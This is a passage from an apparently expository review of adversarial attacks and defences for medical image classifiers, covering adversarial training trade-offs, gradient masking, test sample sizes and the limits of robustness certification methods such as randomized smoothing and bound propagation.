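minimise over θ the average of [ max J(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

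The software runs PGD against the current network, trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats this for every batch. With seven PGD steps, each altered image takes about eight times as much computing as a clean one. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so the network learns to resist only the changes that PGD finds.

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) used adversarial training on three kinds of cancer image. Half the images in each batch were clean and half came from a seven-step PGD attack. The team then tested the networks against perturbations of up to 0.002.

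| Accuracy | Lung CT | Mammogram | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, clean images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary network, PGD | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| Adversarially trained network, PGD | 67.7% | 63.4% | 87.2% |
| Remaining gap to the first row | 7.7 points | 13.0 points | 6.4 points |

Training recovered 36 to 63 points, but every remaining gap is larger than five points. Joel and colleagues don't tabulate the trained networks' accuracy on clean images, so readers can't calculate the networks' drift or tell how much of each gap comes from the training itself. The budget was also only 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is half a grey level and too small a change for an 8-bit file to store. The researchers found that protection weakened as the attacks grew larger. When they trained with too large a budget, the network stopped learning and did badly on both clean and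 attacked images.

Later results are mixed. Among the best is that of Pramana and colleagues, whose question-answering model drifted by seven points after such training. The version that writes out its reasoning did better under attack than the version that answers directly, but worse on clean images. For skin lesions, Neethunath and colleagues trained their five networks with a budget of 2/255 and tested them at 4/255. Under the two-attack test, ConvNeXt reached 73.8% and DenseNet121 47.0%. The two networks designed to be small and fast, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, reached only 0.15% and 7.4%.

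Neethunath and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid such light networks where security matters. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* gives nearly the opposite advice. Without adversarial training, a simple five-layer network resisted attacks on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans better than ResNet50 did, and the paper recommends the smallest adequate model to anyone who can't use a defence. The two results are compatible, because a network can be small by having few layers or by using the low-computation operations that Neethunath and colleagues suspect are fragile. Their attack also left all the unprotected networks except ConvNeXt near zero, so smaller differences between those networks would not have shown.

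### What the protection costs ordinary patients

According to *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), adversarial training usually lowers performance on clean images. The model-complexity study found such a loss on all three of its datasets. One explanation is that networks pick up faint patterns that help with diagnosis but that an attacker can easily alter. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore these patterns, so it loses their diagnostic value. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They combine adversarial training with dual batch normalization, in which the network keeps separate internal statistics for clean and attacked images.

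As with Bortsova and colleagues' pre-trained models, the choice depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the training costs c points of accuracy on clean images and saves s points on attacked ones, and attackers reach a share q of all images. Average accuracy then changes by

q · s − (1 − q) · c

which is positive only if q is greater than c/(s + c). If the training costs one point and saves 40, attackers have to reach more than 1/41 of all images, or 2.4%, before it pays.

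The published results give less favourable break-even points. The first row below uses figures from Pramana and colleagues, and the other rows use figures from Neethunath and colleagues under the two-attack test.

| Model | Cost on clean images (c) | Saving on attacked images (s) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question-answering model | 3.5 points | 59.5 points | 5.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.5 points | 61.1 points | 8.2% |
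| DenseNet121 | 19.4 points | 46.7 points | 29% |
| ResNet50 | 28.8 points | 27.9 points | 51% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 41.5 points | 7.4 points | 85% |
| MobileNetV2 | 15.0 points | 0.15 points | 99% |

No hospital has reason to expect attacks on 5% of its images. In the invented screening programme, attackers altered one image in 1,000. If adversarial training lowered sensitivity on clean images by one percentage point there, the model would miss about six more cancers per round of 100,000 women. The altered images would include only 0.6 cancers per round on average, so raising sensitivity on them by 40 points would prevent about a quarter of one missed cancer.

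Supporters of a threat-based limit would object that this average treats all errors alike. If an error chosen by an attacker does w times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to c/(w · s + c). With c = 1 and s = 40, training is worthwhile at one attack per 1,000 images only if w is at least 25. It might be that high for an autonomous device that decides insurance claims, but that's hard to believe for software that sorts a radiologist's worklist. The attacked share also depends on the defence, since fraudsters have more reason to attack a model known to be easy to fool, so a manufacturer who waits until 2.4% of images are fraudulent before training the model will have waited too long.

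### When the attack is too weak

Even a costly defence may protect less than its test suggests. These are the results of Neethunath and colleagues' five networks after adversarial training, all at 4/255:

| Network | Clean | One step | PGD, 20 steps | APGD and Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| ResNet50 | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
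| MobileNetV2 | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.15% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |

With a drift limit of five points, ConvNeXt passes the one-step test with 1.1 points and the PGD test with 3.6, but fails the last test with 8.5. A manufacturer who stopped at PGD could truthfully report that the model met the limit. EfficientNet-B2 drifts only half a point under PGD, but on clean images it does worse than a program that calls every lesion benign, which would be right about 55% of the time.

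Three of the networks did better under the one-step attack than on clean images, although the attack is meant to cause errors. Something went wrong in their training or testing, so their drift figures are unreliable. Two of them, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B2, also had AUCs below 0.5 on clean images, which means they tended to score benign lesions higher than cancers. ConvNeXt's results fall steadily as the attacks get stronger, as they should, but they come from a single training run, and there's no evidence that a stronger attack wouldn't lower them further.

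Neethunath and colleagues call their final test AutoAttack, after a standard suite of four attacks, but they ran only two of them. One of the missing attacks uses a loss function that normally needs at least three classes, which may be why they left it out of a two-class test.

### Defences that hide the gradient

An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, which *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines as a state in which the gradient doesn't usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. These examples still exist, but PGD can't reach them.

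A developer can produce this effect by accident. Multiplying all the weights of the linear classifier from the beginning by 100 doesn't change any diagnosis at a threshold of 0.5. But the diseased case's sum is now about 200 instead of 2, and its score is so close to 1 that software using 32-bit numbers stores it as exactly 1. The calculated gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD multiplies its step size by zero and returns the image unchanged. The measured drift for such cases falls to zero, although the same images can fool the model as before.

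*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, found zero gradients in two ordinarily trained networks whose outputs were often exactly 0 or 1. It traced the zero gradients to the limited precision of the stored numbers and overcame the problem with a modified loss function.

Random pre-processing can have a similar effect. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence altered each image at random before classifying it. The evaluators plotted the loss around an image and found a spiky surface where an attack that follows the slope would soon get stuck. The surface became much smoother when they switched the randomness off. Two existing tests would have given strong evidence that the original evaluation was untrustworthy.

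Automatic test suites reduce the risk of missing such problems but don't remove it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a classifier with an extra trained network in front of it. The combination had none of the usual components that block gradients, yet it was unusually resistant to gradient attacks and stayed accurate on clean images. The paper presents evidence that the resistance came from gradient masking and discusses the implications for packages such as AutoAttack.

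### Attacks adapted to the defence

In an adaptive attack, the evaluator tailors the attack to the defence. If the defence includes a step that blocks gradients, such as image compression, the evaluator can run the real step when classifying the image and substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the evaluator can average the gradient over many noisy copies.

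*Keep It Real* (2025) used adaptive attacks to test defences that compress and reconstruct each image to remove adversarial changes. One compression model had looked robust because it masked its gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under these attacks. Models that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy. Adaptive tests can therefore support a defence as well as break it, so a manufacturer with a sound defence has a reason to commission them.

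In their chest X-ray audit, Gabriel and Yusuf tried two simple defences against images they had altered to fool the unprotected network. A majority vote over five slightly shifted or flipped copies raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.7%. This is a best case, because an attacker who knew about the vote could target all five copies at once. Blurring the images lowered accuracy to 34.7%. Gabriel and Yusuf take this as evidence that blurring destroys details the network needs. That is plausible, but they don't report accuracy on blurred clean images, which would confirm it.

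*Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* adds a correction step when BioMedCLIP classifies an image, and the same caution applies to it. The step raises accuracy under attack at 1/255 from almost zero to 34.0%, compared with 44.6% on clean images. The drift is still over ten points, even though clean accuracy is already low, and an attack aimed at the correction step itself might increase it.

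A reader can use a few checks to spot a faulty test. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) applies most of them to its own method:

- An attack with many steps should do more damage than one with a single step.
- A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. In two rival defences it did, which the paper treats as a sign of masking.
- As the budget grows very large, accuracy should fall almost to zero.

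The chest X-ray audit can't meet the first check because it used only one kind of attack. It also fails the third check. An effective attacker with a budget of 0.3, which Gabriel and Yusuf describe as nearly a third of the brightness range, could make nearly every answer wrong, but accuracy was still 34.7%. That is about what guessing would achieve with three equally common classes, so the attack's single large step seems to have left the network guessing.

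### Why accuracy rose when the budget doubled

Gabriel and Yusuf report that accuracy rose from 62.0% at a budget of 0.021 to 64.0% at 0.043, then fell to 60.0% at 0.064. The rise, which amounts to three films out of 150, contradicts their description of the decline in accuracy as monotonic.

Sampling error is the obvious explanation for the three-film difference. The 95% confidence intervals, 54.2% to 69.8% and 56.3% to 71.7%, overlap almost completely. Even if the larger budget had corrected three films and spoiled none, a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance a quarter of the time. The audit's own results also differ by one film at 0.021, where the class-by-class counts add up to 92 correct answers but the main result implies 93. A three-film difference is too small to show that larger one-step attacks would generally do less damage in other patients.

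But sampling error can't explain how accuracy could rise, because both budgets were tested on the same 150 films. Any change allowed at 0.021 is also allowed at 0.043, so an attacker with the larger budget could have reused the earlier images and kept accuracy at 62.0% or below. The one-step attack instead moves almost every pixel by the full budget, so it can overshoot an image closer to the original that would have fooled the model. The smaller attack must have flipped at least three films that the model classified correctly under the larger one.

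The rise therefore proves that the attack missed the worst case, at least at 0.043. An evaluator can correct part of the problem by counting a film as wrong if an attack at any budget up to the stated one flips it. A stronger attack would help more. At a budget of 0.004, Joel and colleagues' brain MRI network kept 43.0% accuracy under the one-step attack and 6.4% under PGD, so a stronger attack would probably have pushed the chest X-ray network well below 62.0% too. The audit's conclusion that the network is fragile still holds, since a weak attack can only understate the damage. The attack's weakness would matter a great deal if the audit had found a drift of two points and someone had approved the model on that basis.

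### How many patients a test needs

A good attack on too few patients can also produce a small drift by luck. If it flips none of 100 diseased images that the model had detected, the true flip rate may still be about 3%. A model with a flip rate of 3% would get through 100 cases without a flip 0.97¹⁰⁰ of the time, or just under 5%. In general, no flips in n cases gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

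If the attack flips a few cases, the evaluator must test more cases to support the same claim. The table applies the binomial distribution to a limit of 3%. The last column shows how often a model with a true flip rate of 1% would pass.

| Flips observed | Detected positives needed | Chance that a 1% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 37% |
| Up to 1 | 157 | 53% |
| Up to 2 | 208 | 65% |
| Up to 3 | 257 | 74% |

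A manufacturer with a good model should therefore prefer the larger test, because with 99 cases the model would fail nearly two times in three through bad luck. At a clean sensitivity of 90%, a flip rate of 3% corresponds to a drift of 2.7 points, so these are the numbers of patients needed to support a limit of about three points.

In the screening example, collecting 257 detected cancers would require mammograms from about 50,000 women, unless the evaluator used a collection with extra positive cases. Stricter limits require far more cases. To support the 0.26% flip rate calculated for an attacker with 20 tries, the evaluator would need about 1,150 detected cancers with no flips, which is more than the programme finds in two rounds.

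A small test can show that a model is bad much more easily than it can show that a model is good. Gabriel and Yusuf had only 50 COVID-19 films, but they saw 14 flips, which gives a 95% interval for the flip rate of about 16% to 42%, far above any limit of a few percentage points. If they had seen no flips, the rate could still have been as high as 5.8%.

Sample size should also be counted in patients, because images of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. Wang and colleagues tested on 7,180 tissue images from only 50 patients.

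All of these bounds account only for chance in which patients end up in the test. They don't cover untried attacks, which might include generated X-rays like those of Pal and colleagues. Testing more patients can't make up for a missing attack, because attackers don't choose methods at random the way an evaluator can draw patients. For example, if an evaluator ran PGD on 10,000 images for which the classifier with the multiplied weights had a gradient of zero, PGD would flip none of them, and the formula would put the flip rate below 0.03%. Only a certificate rules out untried changes, and it does so only within its radius.

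## Whether certification can reach clinical images

The radii that researchers have certified so far are small for images as large as those hospitals use. For outlining organs on X-rays, randomized smoothing with a denoiser has reached a certified L2 radius of 0.67. On a full-size mammogram, that radius does not cover an attack that changes every pixel by a single grey level.

### The radius on a full-size image

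If an attacker changes each of d pixels by an amount c, the L2 size of the change is c√d. A radius R therefore covers this change only if c is below R/√d. The table applies this to R = 0.67, and its last column gives the radius needed to cover the common test budget of 2/255.

| Image | Pixels | Change to every pixel covered by R = 0.67 | The same in 12-bit grey levels | Radius needed for 2/255 |
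|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 thumbnail | 784 | 6.1/255 | 98 | 0.22 |
| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 0.76/255 | 12 | 1.76 |
| 512 × 512 CT slice | 262,144 | 0.33/255 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 3328 × 4096 mammogram | 13.6 million | 0.046/255 | 0.74 | 29 |

Smoothing could hardly reach a radius of 29 by adding more noise. Even if the model gave all 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 7.6 times the full range from black to white.

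The table assumes that R stays the same as the image grows, which is too pessimistic for large structures such as lungs. A developer can shrink the mammogram to 208 × 256 by averaging blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, and then smooth the small version. Averaging also shrinks the attack's L2 size by a factor of at least 16. A radius of 0.67 on the small image therefore becomes 10.7 on the original, enough to cover a change of about 12 grey levels to every pixel. But the specks of calcium that can be the first sign of breast cancer may be only a few pixels wide, and averaging would blend them into the background.

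Cutting the mammogram into about 270 tiles of 224 × 224 pixels preserves the detail. Suppose the software recalls a woman if any tile looks suspicious. To certify that it will still detect her cancer, the developer needs a certificate for only one suspicious tile, because an attacker would have to hide all of them. To certify that it won't recall a healthy woman, the developer needs a certificate for every tile, which takes about eight hours at the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues reported. Certifying sensitivity therefore takes much less computation than certifying specificity. However, a model that sees one tile at a time can't compare the two breasts or notice a distortion that spans several tiles.

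### Changes confined to a small area

The grey-level figures in the table apply only to attacks spread over the whole image. If the attacker changes only k pixels, the certificate covers a change of R/√k to each of them, however large the rest of the image is. For a lesion of 20 × 20 pixels and R = 0.67, this is 8.5/255 per pixel, or 137 grey levels in a 12-bit mammogram. A certificate on a large image can therefore still have value against an attacker who alters only the lesion.

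Whether 137 grey levels are enough depends on how clearly the lesion stands out. If the lesion's 400 pixels are brighter than their surroundings by 10% of the range, erasing it takes a change of 0.1 × √400 = 2.0. The certificate covers fading the lesion by a third, but not erasing it.

Erasing a speck of 6 × 6 pixels with the same contrast takes a change of only 0.6, so a certificate with a radius of 0.67 would mean that the model still reports the speck after it has gone. More generally, if a diseased image and a healthy one differ by D, no method can certify the right answer for both beyond a radius of D/2, because some images would then lie within both radii and need two different answers. For the speck, that limit is 0.3, and better algorithms or faster computers can't raise it.

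Current methods perform poorly well below this ceiling, as the steep loss on clavicles showed. But the ceiling means that one radius won't suit every disease. An evaluator could set the radius for each finding from the area and contrast of the smallest lesion that matters, which would give a large radius for pneumonia and a small one for calcium specks.

### Exact verification and bound propagation

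Smoothing treats the network as a black box, but other certification methods analyze its internal arithmetic and need no noise. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main ones.

Many image networks pass each neuron's input through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the permitted changes to the image can't alter the sign of that input, the neuron just multiplies it by a fixed 1 or 0. If they can, an exact verifier has to consider both cases. Thirty such neurons give about a billion combinations. Efficient verifiers rule out most combinations without examining them, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

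The number of undecided neurons tends to rise as the image or the permitted change gets larger. A first layer with 64 filters at full resolution has 3.2 million neurons for a 224 × 224 image and 872 million for the mammogram.

Bound propagation avoids the case-by-case search by calculating a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. The simplest form, interval propagation, carries a lowest and a highest value through each layer. If the lowest possible score for "cancer" is above the highest possible score for "no cancer", the diagnosis can't change. If the ranges overlap, the result is "unknown", even though the model may be stable.

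The ranges are too wide because intervals don't capture how neurons' values depend on each other, and the error multiplies from layer to layer. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − x₂, so each lies between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them to get 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it treats both neurons as able to reach their extremes at once.

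A tighter method, CROWN, tracks how each output depends on the original pixels by bounding it with linear functions of them. It still has to replace the bent ReLU with straight lines. For an input x between −1 and 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at x = 0, where the true output is 0.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how much the links matter when they split networks for handwritten digits between two graphics cards and had to use intervals for some inner layers. The lower bound was practically unchanged for a network labelled 256×2, but it was looser by 5.6 for a 256×4 network and by 792 for a 256×6 one.

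The best verifiers combine both approaches in "branch and bound". They compute linear bounds, and if these are inconclusive, they split an undecided neuron into its two cases and compute tighter bounds for each. This gives a definite answer if it runs long enough, but under a time limit some images remain undecided, and a cautious evaluator has to count those as possible errors.

Memory is another constraint. A single layer connecting 4,096 inputs (the number of pixels in a 64 × 64 image) to 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's other way of dividing the work lowered peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. However, they found that during branch and bound, most of the memory was used to store values for each neuron, which their method doesn't divide.

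### What the verification competitions have reached

Research groups compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 25 sets of problems. For each problem, a verifier must either prove that a stated property holds or find a counterexample. These are results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on six sets that use images.

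| Problem set | Numbers in the input | Weights in the network | Proven | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | up to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
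| VGG16, full-size photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

VGG16 is the most encouraging row for medicine, because many diagnostic models have networks and inputs of about that size. It shows that size alone doesn't prevent verification. But the set had only 18 problems, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them, and proving that altering one pixel can't change the output is far easier than proving it for a whole image. The description gives no perturbation sizes, so the 17 proofs can't be converted into a drift limit. In the aerospace set, whose input is still eleven times smaller than a mammogram, the verifier found only counterexamples.

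These shares differ from certified accuracies because the problems were filtered. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets exclude problems that a basic method could solve, so the shares understate what the verifier can do. The transformer problems also exclude images on which an attack succeeded, which makes the networks look more robust. Most of these problems also had a limit of 100 seconds, whereas a manufacturer certifying a test set once could spend hours on each image. But because the computing required grows exponentially, a hundred times more of it may settle only a few more cases.

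Proofs are also easier for these networks than they would be for a commercial product. The two transformers have only two or three layers, and their training included attacked images. They classified about 60% of clean pictures correctly in a ten-class task. A manufacturer who simplified a diagnostic model that much to obtain proofs would probably harm more patients than attackers do.

None of the image problems in 2025 was medical. The closest set was safeNLP, which includes a 30-input network that screens questions put to medical chatbots. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in that set. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 30 sets with 3,618 problems, and again none is labelled as medical imaging. A device manufacturer could easily close that gap by supplying a chest X-ray model, much as Collins Aerospace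 supplied a realistic aircraft maintenance problem to strengthen ties between the aerospace industry and verification researchers.

One verifier has been used on medical scans, but with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) explain in *NNV3* that outlining organs on an X-ray produces too many outputs for exact verification. Their software instead samples random changes to the image and estimates a range that should contain nearly all the results. In a test on an object detector, 9,230 samples per property gave 99.9% confidence that the result of a new random change would fall within the range at least 99.9% of the time. This guarantee is useful for scanner noise, but an attacker would look for the remaining 0.1% of changes.

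### Certificates that turn out to be false

A proof covers only the mathematics, so the software that applies it may still contain mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several such mistakes in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues.

That certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, L, an upper limit on how fast the gap between two of the network's scores can change as the image changes. If the winning score leads by 3 and L is 10, no change with an L2 size below 0.3 can alter the answer. The check takes almost no time once L is known, needs no noisy copies, and works on the unmodified network. The usual way to obtain L is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a change. Ten layers that can each double a change give L = 1,024, although almost no change would double at every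 layer. The certified radius for a lead of 3 would then be about 0.003.

Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. But a programming error in Leino and colleagues' software made it calculate a value of L that was far too small, and it reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. The certificate implied that changes within the radius could lower accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points, but the adversarial examples lowered it by more than 80.

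They responded by writing a new certifier whose code a separate program has checked against its mathematical specification. It handles fully connected ReLU networks, which are simpler than most diagnostic models. For other models, regulators can use an easier safeguard and run PGD attacks inside the certified radius, where a single successful attack proves that the certificate is false. This check would have exposed the error at once.

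VNN-COMP has had false proofs as well. In 2025 the tool NNV, the predecessor of NNV3, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences, counterexamples contradicted 19 of these proofs. This may be because one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Rounding also complicates certification, because the same image can produce slightly different scores on different hardware. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. For 2026, the organisers settled disputes by running each counterexample on a fixed software version, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this can't set a standard for every implementation. For a medical device, the certificate could specify the hardware and software it applies to, or require a lead in the scores too large for rounding to reverse.

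### Certifying the confidence score

An attack can also distort a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) try to put an upper limit on how large an attack can make the gap between the two.

They sort cases into bins by confidence and measure the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. For a change of up to R, they then claim that

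miscalibration under attack ≤ clean miscalibration + √( ln(2/α) / 2m ) + L · R

Here m is the number of cases in the bin, α is the accepted chance of error (5%), and L is the steepest slope of the confidence score among those cases. The middle term accounts for random variation in the sample, and the last term accounts for the attack. The method needs no retraining and works on any network that has a gradient.

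Fillioux and colleagues tested it on 11 collections of small medical images from MedMNIST with four networks, four attacks and random noise, all at R = 0.1. Even on a 28 × 28 image, that radius amounts to less than one grey level per pixel. The table gives the range across the four attacks and random noise for three of the networks. The gap is the average difference between the claimed limit and the measured miscalibration.

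| Network and data | Bins within the limit | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti, eight collections | 91–99% | 32–45 points |
| ViT-S, eight collections | 90–98% | 39–50 points |
| ResNet-18, eight collections | 95–99% | 44–59 points |
| ResNet-18, three collections with shifted test data | 23–57% | 17–32 points |

The coverage is about twice that of the comparison methods. But the limit is typically 40 points too high, so if attacks really threw confidence off by 10 points, the certificate would allow for 50. A limit that loose can't help an evaluator decide whether a drift of five points is acceptable.

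The limit can also fail, because L is an approximation. Fillioux and colleagues take the slope at the original image and assume it describes the whole surrounding region, but the score may be flat at that image and drop sharply a short distance away. In the classifier whose weights were multiplied by 100, the calculated gradient was exactly zero, so this method would certify that no attack could change the confidence. Masked gradients would therefore make the certificate unreliable, as they do PGD.

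The middle term also has a gap, because it limits how far accuracy in a random sample strays from the true accuracy, and an attacker doesn't sample at random. If L were a true upper limit and the confidence stayed above one half, the attack couldn't change the diagnosis or lower accuracy. Otherwise, the formula doesn't limit how many answers the attack turns wrong. For the transformers in the table, three of the attacks broke the limit in 9% or 10% of bins, more than the 5% that α might suggest.

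Sample size is an obstacle even if both problems are solved. With 50 cases in a bin, the middle term alone is 19 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 2,050 cases per bin, or more than 10,000 for five equally filled bins. In practice, confident answers concentrate in the top bin, leaving others almost empty. Fillioux and colleagues tried using bins with equal numbers of cases, but the bins often nearly overlapped.

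They present the work as exploratory and acknowledge these limitations, including that a well-calibrated model may still misdiagnose attacked images. A verified Lipschitz constant like Tobler and colleagues' would make the last term reliable but would probably raise the limit even further. Training networks to have gentler slopes would lower the limit, but the method would no longer apply to a model already on the market.

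### Scans with many slices and several findings

A CT scan of 300 slices has about 79 million voxels, or 3D pixels. If every voxel changes by the same amount, R = 0.67 covers a change of only 0.02/255 per voxel, which is a third of a grey level in 12-bit data. Smoothing also requires running the model on the whole volume for each noisy copy, so 100,000 copies would take 28 hours at one second per copy.

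Researchers have barely begun to apply exact methods to such data. NNV3 accepts volumes, and Tumlin and colleagues mention 3D medical models as a possible use, but they tested volume support on four-frame videos of handwritten digits. NNV3 verified seven of ten videos at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 3/255. It can't yet handle attention, which the transformers in many newer medical models use.

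A partial remedy is to certify only a small cube around a suspected nodule. For a cube of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels, a radius of 0.67 covers a change of about 15 grey levels in each voxel. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the separate program that finds the nodule, so an attacker can bypass the certified model by making that program miss the nodule.

Images with several findings are easier to handle. Most certificates assume a single answer, and Fillioux and colleagues left out MedMNIST's chest X-ray collection because its films can have several labels. But with smoothing, a developer can count a separate yes-or-no vote for each finding on the same noisy copies of the image. Keeping the total chance of a false certificate at 0.1% for 15 findings requires a stricter error rate for each vote, which lowers the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25 only from 0.95 to 0.93.

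Deciding how to use 15 different radii is harder. If a collapsed lung has a radius of 0.6 and a nodule 0.1, the guarantee that the whole report won't change extends only to 0.1. An evaluator who required the whole report to stay the same would reject most models because of their least stable finding, which might be harmless. Separate limits for each dangerous finding would be more useful, as the threat-based view also suggests.

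### Changes that norms describe badly

When a sharp black-and-white edge 224 pixels long moves sideways by one pixel, 224 pixels change by the full range. The L2 size of that change is √224, or about 15, which is 22 times the 0.67 radius, yet the shift wouldn't matter to a radiologist. Erasing the calcium speck had a size of only 0.6, but it could prevent a woman from being diagnosed early. A certificate based on the L2 norm can therefore cover a clinically important change while excluding a harmless one.

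For rotation, a verifier can work with the angle instead of the pixels. The angle is a single number, so the √d problem disappears. VNN-COMP includes MetaRoom, a set of 100 problems in which a camera moves or turns slightly in a room. In 2025 the best tools solved at least 99 of them. However, the angles are around 0.00025 degrees. Covering one degree in each direction in steps of that size would take about 4,000 proofs per image, and patients are rarely positioned to within a degree.

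Another set of 72 problems uses an image generator to produce slanted handwritten digits, and several tools solved them all. A proof covers every image the generator can make from the permitted settings. With a generator trained on blurred or tilted scans, a proof could cover realistic clinical changes, including the worst ones, which the random tests proposed by supporters of the system view might miss. But the proof wouldn't apply to any artefact the generator can't produce.

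### The certified model and the approved device

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of it, and the certificate applies only to that vote. If a regulator has approved a product that reads each scan once without noise, a certificate for its smoothed version guarantees nothing about the approved product. The two may disagree even on unaltered images, so the trial that established the product's sensitivity doesn't automatically apply to the smoothed version.

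A manufacturer could submit the smoothed model as the device and test that in the clinic. The proof would then cover the model used on patients, but that model is less accurate on clean images and sometimes returns no prediction. A product already in use would probably need a new clinical evaluation. Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates avoid the mismatch because they analyse the original network, but nobody seems to have used them to prove a useful radius for a diagnostic model at full clinical resolution.

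The manufacturer could also run both the original network and the smoothed model, and send a scan to a radiologist whenever they disagree or the smoothed model's certificate is too small. If both would flag the unaltered scan, an attacker who wants a false all-clear would also have to fool the smoothed model, which is almost certainly impossible within the certified radius. The original network would still handle most scans at its usual accuracy, but every scan would need a hundred or more extra passes through the smoothed model, and many more for a large certificate.
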